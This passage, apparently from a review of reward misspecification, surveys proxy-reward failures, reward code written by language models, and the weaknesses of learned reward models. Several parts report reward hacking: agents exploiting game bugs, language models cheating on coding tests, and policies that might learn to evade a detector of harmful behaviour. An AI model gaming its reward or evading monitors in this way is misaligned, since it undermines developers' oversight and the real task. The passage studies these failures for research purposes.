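- **Wrong scope:** the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speed only on highways may push its congestion onto local streets.

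The main experiment varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Ontology | Yes, sharply |
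| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, sharply |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontology | Yes, sharply |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth flying too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Ontology | No |
| Blood sugar | Counts health risk instead of cost | Ontology | Yes, without a sharp change |

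Only one of the four misweighted proxies did harm, compared with three of the four that measured the wrong quantity. This fits the intuition that getting a weight slightly wrong is safer than measuring the wrong quantity, but four cases of each are too few to establish a rule.

### Why stopping a car raises average speed

Average speed serves as a proxy for commute time because faster traffic normally means shorter commutes, but a policy can raise the average speed while making the average commute longer. Suppose 20 cars are on a one-kilometer stretch of highway and one more car is waiting on the ramp. If it merges, the highway cars slow from 30 to 27 meters per second, and the merging car averages 20. The average speed is 26.7 meters per second and the average trip takes 38 seconds. If the policy holds the car on the ramp, the others stay at 30 meters per second and the average speed rises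 to 28.6. But once the car has waited ten minutes, the average trip has reached 60 seconds, and it keeps growing as the car waits.

A stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own small share, however long it waits, but its commute time can grow without limit. The proxy (average speed) therefore agrees with the true reward (commute time) until a car stops, and then the two disagree strongly. Only the larger networks stopped the car. Merging and waiting are separate strategies, so a small advantage in the score can switch a policy from one to the other.

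Strategy changed in a similar way in the COVID simulation. The policy chose each day whether to tighten, loosen or keep the restrictions, and its proxy counted public health and the economy but not political cost. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, so the policy scored very well on the proxy. But people faced strict rules when they could see few signs of an epidemic, which may cause unrest. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how much the designer cares about political cost.

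Because the simulators stayed the same, these sharp changes between smaller and larger networks don't show what happens when the world changes.

### Harmless proxies and a gradual failure

Contrary to the common view of coded objectives, the blood-sugar proxy failed gradually as agents became more capable. It rewarded low medical risk, while the true reward was low total cost, which a patient with little money might prefer. Larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency-room visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. Even so, the larger networks' treatment cost more overall.

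Penalizing shooting in the game Riverraid did no harm on average, although it looks like a worse mistake because players score by shooting enemies. Larger networks flew better and survived much longer, and they earned points by passing checkpoints, so the game score rose along with the proxy. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running, which let them survive without shooting.

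Whether a proxy is harmless can also depend on how an agent becomes more capable. The Riverraid proxy that gave smooth flying too little weight did no harm as networks grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose with the proxy and then fell, which is overoptimization. When they let the policy in the traffic simulator control acceleration more finely, the true reward fell while the proxy stayed about the same.

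Checking the correlation between the proxy and true rewards would not have been enough to catch the harmful proxies either. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 runs per policy, both early in training and when the proxy reward was highest. In most cases it was strongly positive, even for proxies that did harm. The correlation reflects only the behavior in those runs, and a more capable agent may find a strategy that does not appear in them.

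Newer evidence on capability comes largely from language models working on programming tasks, and it is mixed. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that the software company Cursor found more cheating in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Tests with ImpossibleBench showed the same pattern, except among Anthropic's Claude models, while tests with SpecBench showed less cheating in more capable models. Unlike Pan and colleagues' experiments, these studies compare released models that differ in their training as well as their capability. Rogero also notes that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may do so on harder versions. A stronger model may therefore cheat less on a fixed test simply because it can pass honestly. Rogero finds clearer evidence that exploits become more sophisticated as models improve.

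### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

Because a sharp change gives little warning, Pan and colleagues tested whether a detector could recognize harmful policies without seeing the true reward. They gave it a trusted policy, a fairly small network that people had checked and found acceptable. The detector ran an unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compared the probabilities of its actions with those the trusted policy would assign in the same situation. One way to compare two sets of probabilities P and Q is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each is from their average M:

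$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

If the trusted policy brakes 90% of the time and the unknown one 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. It is 0 when they behave identically and 0.69 when they never choose the same action. The detector averaged these values over a run and treated a higher average as more suspicious.

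The test used 74 policies in five groups. One of the researchers had labeled 38 of them problematic and the rest acceptable based on their true reward, after discarding unclear cases. Each detector was scored on how often it gave a problematic policy a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one from the same group, so guessing would give 50%. The detector based on average divergence scored 89% on one traffic group, but only 53% on the average-speed proxy and 45% on the COVID proxy. Another detector, which used the difference between the largest and smallest values of a similar distance within each run, scored 88% on the COVID proxy and 57% on the proxy that measured speed only near the merge. Every detector that Pan and colleagues report scored below 60% on at least one group.

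The groups were small. One had seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so a single pair changes the result by almost five percentage points. Even with more data, the approach could flag a better driver as a problem, because distance from a trusted policy shows only that an agent behaves differently, not that it behaves worse.

Pan and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually train policies to avoid whatever a detector flags, but warn that the detector would then have to withstand optimization by the policy. A traffic policy trained this way might learn to merge the car, or to keep the car on the ramp in a way the detector doesn't flag.

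## Reward programs written by language models

People wrote almost all the coded rewards in the catalogs and in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Since 2023, researchers have also had language models write rewards. A model can produce hundreds of candidate programs for one task, and a computer can test them all and keep the one that works best. That program is still a coded objective that people can read, but training may begin before anyone has done so.

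### The loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a short task description and the part of a simulator's source code that lists the available variables, such as joint angles and object positions. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs, and a training algorithm trained a policy on each. A separate program, the fitness function, scored the policies. GPT-4 then received the best program, its score and a record of how the values of its terms had changed during training, and wrote 16 revised versions. The researchers ran this five-round search five times per task, producing up to 400 programs.

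The record shows which reward terms the policy responds to. If a penalty stays flat throughout training, for example, the language model can rescale or remove it. With the record, the generated rewards beat experts' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. Removing the record lowered the average score on nine of those tasks by 28.6%.

This loop has two coded objectives, the generated reward that policies train on and the fitness function that the search uses to pick rewards. If the fitness function is wrong, the search favors rewards that score well because of the error. Ma and colleagues found a mild case of this in a simulated humanoid trained to run. When a person's written comments guided the revisions, the humanoid ran a bit slower but more steadily than the one from the automatic search, and a large majority of 20 people who compared videos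 preferred it.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 revise the reward code after a user watches a video of the trained policy and describes what is wrong. A four-legged robot trained to lie down first lay the wrong way up, and one sentence of feedback fixed it. The generated rewards matched or beat experts' rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, and six new movements succeeded at least 94% of the time. In a door-opening task, a generated reward did better than the expert's partly because it left out the last stage, steadying the door. The success rate doesn't show whether the user would have wanted the door steadied.

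Later systems change parts of the loop. In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried Eureka's original prompt on a robot hand that had to rotate objects, in a simulator with over 70 variables. The solve rate was 0% with all five language models. Eureka had added a fixed success bonus to whatever reward the model wrote, regardless of that reward's scale. Field and colleagues let the model scale the bonus and a penalty for failure, and they listed every variable by name. The solve rate rose to 84% with GPT-4o and to between 10% and 31% with the other models.

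### Two ways the code goes wrong

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller loop in 13 environments: nine grid games and four simulated robot tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote one reward program, which they tested in a short trial run and checked automatically for signs of trouble. The model could revise the program up to three times before full training. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The table gives success rates for this game and four others.

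| Game | No added reward | First draft | After revision | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

In FourRooms and LavaGap, the agents did best with no added reward at all.

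The first drafts had two main faults. Some gave bonuses that the agent could keep collecting without completing the task. A program for DoorKey-8×8 gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles collecting it and succeeded only about 5% of the time. Some drafts also misused the interface, for example by treating the game's action numbers as compass directions or reading fields that the documentation didn't list.

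Better documentation largely prevented the second fault. When the prompt defined every action and field, every program that Wang and colleagues evaluated passed automated checks for invalid actions and undocumented fields. These checks don't detect when a program uses a documented field that is wrong for the task, which is the kind of error that led to the flipped brick.

### A bonus worth more than the goal

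Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and a generated program adds 0.02 for every step the agent holds the key. After picking up the key, the agent can reach the goal in 40 steps or stand still for the remaining 480. Reaching the goal earns 40 × 0.02 + 1 = 1.8, and standing still earns 480 × 0.02 = 9.6.

Training usually discounts later rewards, which narrows the gap. Wang and colleagues used a discount factor γ of 0.99, so a reward t steps away counts for 0.99 to the power t of its size. Standing still is then worth

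$$0.02 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{480}}{1 - 0.99} = 1.98$$

Finishing earns 0.66 in bonuses and 0.67 for the goal, a total of 1.33, which is still less than the agent earns by standing still. With this discount factor, a bonus repeated forever is worth 100 times its size, so a bonus above 0.01 per step is worth more than a goal reward of 1. One of Haiku's first drafts for DoorKey-8×8 gave exactly 0.01 per step for holding the key, and its trial run succeeded 29% of the time. Haiku then replaced that bonus with a reward for progress across the grid, which raised success to 67%.

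Potential-based shaping, the method that rewards changes in a potential Φ, avoids the problem. Let Φ be 0.5 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including when the episode ends. The extra reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is then 0.495 for picking up the key, −0.005 for each further step of holding it, and −0.5 for the last step. Over a whole episode of T steps, the discounted terms cancel in pairs:

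$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = 0$$

| Behavior after reaching the key | Goal only | With repeated bonus | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal 40 steps later | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Stands still for 480 steps | 0 | 1.98 | 0 |

The agent still gets an early reward for finding the key, which can help it learn, but it gains nothing by waiting. Wang and colleagues didn't require generated rewards to take this form, so those rewards may change which policy is best. Even a one-time bonus can do this, for example by making it worthwhile to fetch a key the agent doesn't need.

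### How much revision helps

The rise from 58.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8 overstates what the model learned from the trial runs, because the revision prompt also included a list of common mistakes that the first prompt lacked. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter comparison in which both prompts included the same warnings and the full documentation. Each revised program and its unrevised counterpart started from the same draft.

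| Model writing the code | Game | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Five of the six averages rose, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. Without that correction, six independent tests at the 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time. With only ten runs per row, the experiment could easily miss a real benefit. A good first prompt can also leave little to fix, as with DeepSeek on DoorKey-8×8.

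Another control supports this interpretation. When Haiku revised its code using only the numbers from the trial run, the success rate on KeyCorridor was 11.5%. Adding the general list of mistakes raised it to 70.7%. Adding a diagnosis of the particular program as well raised it to 86.7%, but this second increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

The automatic diagnosis can also do harm. It warned of exploitation whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. Two of the simulated robot tasks had no definition of success, so their recorded success rate was always zero and the warning appeared every time. In response, the model kept removing useful terms from the rewards it wrote.

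The reward program a model writes can affect a policy's success rate far more than chance in training does. Wang and colleagues trained ten policies on DoorKey-8×8 with the same reward program, and the policies' success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. When they trained one policy on each of ten programs, the standard deviation was 47.5 points. The largest possible standard deviation for ten success rates is about 53 points, when half are 0% and half are 100%, so most of these programs must have led to nearly complete success or nearly complete failure.

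A fuller test trained policies on every combination of five programs and five random starting points. Differences between programs accounted for 96% of the variance on DoorKey-8×8, with a 95% interval from 66% to 100%. The estimates were 50% on KeyCorridor and 7% for a simulated hopping robot, both with very wide intervals. Where the program matters most, trying several may work as well as carefully repairing one. A search that started from two drafts and revised them without a diagnosis averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Haiku's revisions, which were based on a diagnosis, averaged 94.6% and 46.5% with the same number of model calls and training episodes. Neither difference was statistically significant.

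### Does the search favor code that works only in the simulator?

The search ranks reward programs by how well the policies trained with them do in simulation, so it could favor policies that depend on the simulator's mistakes. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes one way this could happen. A policy can raise its simulated score by straining the motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to prefer reward programs that penalize neither.

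DrEureka tested reward programs written by a language model on a four-legged robot that had to run at 2 meters per second. The policy trained with a plain Eureka reward ran at 1.83 meters per second in simulation, dragging three feet and its hip along the ground, but the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. When the prompt also asked for steady, smooth movement, the policy ran at 1.70 meters per second in simulation and 1.21 in reality. Ranking the two reward programs by simulated speed would therefore favor the first, even though its policy failed on the real robot.

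This failure was abrupt and complete, as the common view expects of coded objectives, but the same loop with a different prompt produced a partial loss of speed. The experiment also varied the prompt rather than the amount of searching, so it doesn't establish that the search caused the failure. Researchers could test this by running policies from early and late rounds of one search on the robot.

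Reward programs written without any search can fail on real data. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) describes a test in which people steered a real robot through successful and failed attempts at a task, and generated reward programs scored the recordings. Programs that a language model wrote in one attempt ranked the success above the failure only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Programs written with guidance from the paper's causal model did so about 96% of the time. The test didn't involve training, so it shows only how well the programs judge behavior. A search might also have removed some of the bad ones.

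Transfer also depends on the range of physical conditions used in training. Ma and colleagues kept the safer reward fixed and randomly varied properties such as friction and mass during training, so that the policy would cope with different conditions. The real robot averaged 1.66 meters per second with ranges that GPT-4 chose after seeing which values the first policy could handle, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed setup. When GPT-4 chose the ranges without that information, 15 of 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and the average speed was 0.09 meters per second.

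Some policies did as well or better outside the simulator. A robot trained with the same method to balance on a yoga ball lasted an average of 10.7 seconds in simulation and 15.4 in the laboratory, probably because the simulation included many disturbances. Field and colleagues found that in simulation, their best generated reward made a robot hand rotate an object faster than a human-written reward did, but the hand kept control of the object for 24.1 seconds, compared with 27.2 for the human-written reward. On the real hand, they report that policies from generated rewards were both faster and more stable. Xie and colleagues also had a real arm pick up and stack cubes, but gave no success rates. All three teams adapted their training to the hardware, for instance by adding random noise or by training a second policy that used only the real robot's sensors. These results therefore show that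 generated rewards can transfer, but not that searching for them in a simulator is safe without such adaptations.

### Rules that a language model applies

Conversation has no simulator variable that measures success, and people's preferences are hard to write as code. *AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) used a language model to extract rules from preference data. For each of 256 pairs of responses, DeepSeek-R1 explained why one was better. It then turned its reasoning into rules and merged those that overlapped. One rule requires the assistant to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous.

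During training, a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, decides whether a response satisfies each of the K rules. The total reward is

$$r = 10 \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i - 7.5 + r_{\text{learned}} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Each s is 1 for yes and 0 for no, r_learned is the score from an ordinary learned reward model, and the last term is the usual penalty on KL divergence. With 20 rules, each yes would add 0.5.

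This objective is only partly coded. A formula averages the answers, but one neural network decides each answer and another supplies the learned score. A person can read and edit the rules but may not be able to predict how Llama will apply them. When Wang and Xiong asked Llama the same question 100 times with random sampling, an average of about 83% of its answers agreed with the majority, compared with about 54% for coin flips. They turned sampling off during training, so the answers were repeatable but not necessarily correct.

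To test whether the model would exploit the reward, the researchers trained it for two passes through the data and compared it with three runs that used the same learned reward model without the rules. GPT-4o judged responses from each stage of training against those of the starting model. After step 52, two of the three runs without rules got worse, including one with a penalty on long responses. The run with rules held steady, but so did the third run without rules, whose training settings had been tuned to control length. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of instruction following, the run with rules scored about 5 percentage points higher than all three.

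This is weak evidence that the rules reduce exploitation. Each check used only 128 examples, so a win rate of 20% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The rules also may not have caused the difference, because Llama was instructed to answer yes only if the response was also concise. In a larger comparison on AlpacaEval 2.0, the full method had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4, compared with 16.8% for the best run without rules. Two versions that lacked the conciseness instruction, the scaling of the rule score, or both won only 14.5% and 16.5%.

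## How a learned reward model scores unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks like those behind AutoRule's reward multiply their inputs by weights, add constants and pass each result through a simple function, repeating this layer by layer. These steps work on any input in the right format, so a reward model trained on videos of a robot arm also returns a score for a screen of static. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, points out that standard reward models return only a single number, which doesn't reflect how little of all possible text their training data covered.

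The reward model's scores can also imply great confidence. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 5 corresponds to a prediction that 99.3% of judges will choose the higher-scoring clip, whether the network saw thousands of similar clips in training or none.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on various curves and examined their predictions outside the range of the training data. Along any direction away from the origin, the predictions almost immediately became nearly linear, and straight lines fitted to them explained more than 99% of their variation. Xu and colleagues proved this for two-layer networks under idealized conditions, including infinite width and a squared-error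 loss, and observed the same pattern in experiments with other depths and widths.

Suppose the true reward for a lift is again minus its distance from 5 cm, but the training data only cover lifts of 0 to 4 cm. In that range the true reward is exactly h − 5, where h is the height. If the network learns this line and continues it, its scores are as follows:

| Height | True reward | Network's score | Error |
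|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 cm | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 cm | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| 10 cm | −5 | +5 | 10 |
| 20 cm | −15 | +15 | 30 |

Above 5 cm the error is 2(h − 5), which grows smoothly and without limit. The hand-coded version of this rule scores a 40 cm lift at −35, while the network scores it at +35. Testing the network on new lifts of up to 4 cm would not reveal the problem, because its scores in that range are exactly right.

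Better data can fix this. If the training lifts went up to 10 cm, the network would have to learn the peak at 5 cm, and continuing its line past 10 cm would give the right answer. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, networks extrapolated well when the true function was a straight line and the training data covered enough directions, but they generally failed on functions such as squares and cosines. Networks with activation functions other than ReLU extrapolated differently, and did well mainly when the activation function resembled the function they had to learn.

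### Scores that return to an average

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained image and text networks on eight datasets and then gave them unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs and sketches. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs moved closer to a constant. This constant was roughly the best single guess a network could make without seeing the input, which for a squared-error loss is the average training label.

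If the training lifts were spread evenly between 0 and 4 cm, their average reward would be −3. A network that reverted to this average would score a 20 cm lift at −3, far above the true reward of −15. But that score is still lower than the −1 for a 4 cm lift, so the arm would gain nothing by lifting too high.

Kang and colleagues attribute the effect to the weights in each layer of a trained network, which respond most strongly to patterns that were common in training. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns poorly, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants that the layers add largely determine the output.

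The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues moved inputs further and further along a line, so the input values kept growing. Kang and colleagues used high-dimensional inputs and mostly changed their content, and their theoretical analysis limits input size. A reward model that takes a height as input is therefore more likely to extrapolate in a straight line, while one that takes video or text may be more likely to revert to an average. Kang and colleagues did not test reward models trained on comparisons, and they write that they cannot yet fully predict when reversion will occur.

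A system can become more cautious when its predicted rewards revert to the average on unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, a network predicted a reward of +1 for labeling an image correctly, −4 for labeling it wrongly and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, a blind guess is worth −3.5 on average. As the images became noisier, the predicted reward for each label approached −3.5 and the system declined more often. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images never declined.

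Outputs did not always revert to the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs gave higher ages as the researchers added speckled noise, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. When the researchers altered images of handwritten digits to mislead a classifier, its outputs moved further from the constant, even though the images were less familiar than the training data. This second exception is especially relevant to reward models because training a policy also searches for inputs that produce extreme scores, though only among behaviors the policy can carry out.

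### Features that accompany success

A reward model can also be wrong about which features matter. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this in three simulated robot tasks. A program compared pairs of attempts using the true reward, and a network learned a reward function from 52,326 of these comparisons. The researchers then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

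| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the policy trained on it than for the policy that did the task properly (45.0 versus 3.4 in the reaching task). The low success rates therefore did not come from poor policy training.

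The feeding robot's reward network failed in the same way as the network in the lifting example. Nearly all attempts in the data approached the person's mouth from the front, so the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth predicted success about as well as the distance between them. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The policy therefore moved the spoon toward the head and even behind it.

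The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, faster movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected the network's accuracy on ordinary attempts, but the policy could spin so fast that speed accounted for most of its predicted reward. Removing the inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance. Removing inputs did not help the feeding robot, because the true reward does depend on the spoon's position and the network had learned to use that position in the wrong way.

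Test accuracy did not reliably reveal these problems. Tien and colleagues simulated imperfect judges, including one who sometimes chose the worse of two similar attempts and one who skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad. The resulting reward models were at least as accurate in tests as the one trained by a perfect judge, but they produced much worse policies. Some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data.

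Leaving information out of the reward model's input lowered success even more. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, policies succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model received information about the food and 4.0% when it did not. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the information was needed to compute the reward rather than to control the robot.

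For itch scratching, an extra input indicating whether the robot had just made a successful scratching motion helped when more data and a larger network were not enough. This input is a predicate like those in coded rewards, so someone has to define scratching and measure it correctly.

### Rewards that fail a new agent

A learned reward model can appear to work because the agent trained alongside it stays in situations that the model scores correctly. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the finished reward model and using it to train a new agent from scratch.

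One of their tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The first agent supplied the clips for comparison while it learned, and the researchers varied its total training from 1 million to 8 million steps without changing the number of comparisons. For each amount of training, they trained ten reward models, then trained five new agents on each. When the first agent trained longer, it performed better by the true reward, but the new agents performed worse.

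McKinney and colleagues suggest that the well-trained first agent gave the reward model too many clips of good running. A new agent starts with random movements, so it needs a reward that distinguishes terrible running from merely bad running, and the reward model had been trained on few such comparisons. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the effect of longer training was not clear in their simpler grid environments.

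One of those grids has two rooms, and the agent gets its true reward for staying in the inner one. The first agent stayed there, which left little data about the outer room, and the networks wrongly gave some places in the outer room very high scores. Some new agents pursued those scores and earned almost no true reward, although others did better than the first agent. Averaging five networks removed the failures in this grid.

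A learned reward model is trained on comparisons of the first agent's own behavior, so that agent's success is weaker evidence that the reward is sound than it would be for a coded reward program. A program can also have loopholes, but its scores do not depend on which agent came first.

### Small rewrites and large changes

The errors described so far mostly grow with distance from the training data, but text reward models can also score inputs that mean the same thing very differently. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of rewriting to RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model must choose the better of two responses. The changes either preserved the meaning or at least should not have affected which response was better. The table gives the accuracy of three of the ten models before and after five of these changes. Guessing would give 50%.

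| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2-Reward 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces added around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 93% → 92% |
| Prompt and responses paraphrased | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by identical-looking ones from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats swapped in math problems | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
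| "Bad" added to each line of correct code, "good" to each line of faulty code | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

The last change affected a fourth model most, reducing its accuracy from 96% to 10%. The model nearly always chose the faulty program, even though the comments do not affect what the code does. When the researchers instead added "bad" to every line of both programs, the accuracy of the three models in the table fell by no more than two percentage points. The misleading contrast between the labels therefore caused the errors, rather than the presence of comments.

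The math result looks like a text version of causal confusion. In RewardBench's math problems, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box, while the wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats doesn't change the mathematics, so a model that loses 22 points must have been relying partly on the format. InternLM2 lost nothing, so not all reward models have this weakness.

These are abrupt changes in score, which people commonly associate with programs. The numbers may understate the problem, since Wu and colleagues did not tailor the rewrites to particular models and expect tailored attacks to do more damage. Some raw scores also changed a lot even when the ranking stayed the same. But a language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a few by hand, so some may have changed the meaning.

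Training can reduce this sensitivity. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with an extra penalty whenever a response and its paraphrase received different scores:

$$\big(R(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(R(x,y) - R(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

Here, s is the human rating of response y to prompt x, ỹ is the paraphrase, and α sets the strength of the penalty. On a set of difficult conversations, rewriting lowered an ordinary model's accuracy by 16.6 points, from 70.6% to 54.1%. With the penalty, accuracy fell by 8.7 points, from 66.4% to 57.7%, which was worse than the ordinary model on the original test but better on the rewritten one. The model trained with the penalty was also more robust to kinds of rewriting not used in training.

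### Accuracy and confidence under shift

Errors are less dangerous if the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the comparisons in which it is 80% confident. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model that judged English summaries. They translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

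| What they translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Unfamiliar responses hurt the reward model's scoring more than unfamiliar prompts did, so for this model, a shift in responses caused by optimization could do more damage than a similar shift in what users ask.

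LeVine and colleagues also varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing random words. With a few changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which left the model overconfident. With many changes, the responses were close to nonsense, and often neither was better. Confidence dropped too, and calibration became better than on the original text. The drop in confidence fits Kang and colleagues' finding, because a model that gives two responses the same average score assigns each a 50% chance of being better. Calibration was worst when the responses still resembled the training data.

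LeVine and colleagues tested a single early model, but newer ones also have trouble with unusual requests. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that each came with four responses in different styles, only one of which suited the prompt. For example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another asked for an explanation for teenagers. The best model chose correctly between two responses 69.97% of the time. The best score for picking the right response out of four was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing.

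Zhou and Li also phrased each prompt in three ways. Skywork-Reward-V2, the most accurate model on pairs, ranked the four responses identically under all three phrasings in 57.95% of cases. A much larger language model that had to write out a full ranking was almost as accurate on pairs, but its rankings matched across the phrasings in only 16.34% of cases. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and Zhou and Li did not train policies on any of the rewards. Because they did not report accuracy before and after a shift, their figures show how difficult unusual preferences are for the models, but not whether accuracy declined as it did in LeVine and colleagues' test.

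Some newer results on calibration are better. *RewardUQ* trained reward models on one set of preferences, tested them on RewardBench and found calibration errors below 10 points. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* needed only about a hundred labels to calibrate and stayed reliable during training. But its calibration did not hold on problems that the policy mostly failed, where the judge was less useful for training than an answer key.

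### What uncertainty estimates miss

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs would help even if the scores themselves were unreliable. LeVine and colleagues tried a measure called the energy score, which uses only the scores of the two responses:

$$S = -\log\big(e^{R(a)} + e^{R(b)}\big)$$

A higher S is supposed to mean a less familiar pair. Given one translated and one untranslated example, S was higher for the translated one 63% of the time when only the prompt was in another language, 73% when only the responses were, and 77% when both were. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

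The energy score is also poor at detecting exploitable errors, because a high reward makes an input look familiar. In the lifting example, lifts of 3 and 4 cm score −2 and −1, which gives S = 0.69. Replacing the 3 cm lift with an absurd 20 cm lift lowers S to −15, which indicates a much more familiar pair.

Other methods estimate uncertainty separately from the reward. *RewardUQ* compared four of them: two that train several sets of weights, one that randomly switches off parts of a network, and one that uses Bayesian statistics. No method was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method. The comparison did not include training policies on the rewards.

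The Bayesian method gives an idea of what such estimates leave out. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of features and calculates how precisely the comparisons determine the weights. If height h is the only feature, its uncertainty is

$$u(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\lambda + \sum_i (\Delta h_i)^2}}$$

where each Δh is the difference in height between two compared lifts and λ is a small constant. With λ = 1 and 100 comparisons of lifts spread evenly between 0 and 4 cm, the uncertainty is about 0.24 at 4 cm and 1.2 at 20 cm. It does rise outside the training data, as it should. But the score at 20 cm is wrong by 30, or about 25 times the estimated uncertainty. The calculation allows for doubt about the slope of the line but takes for granted that the line continues.

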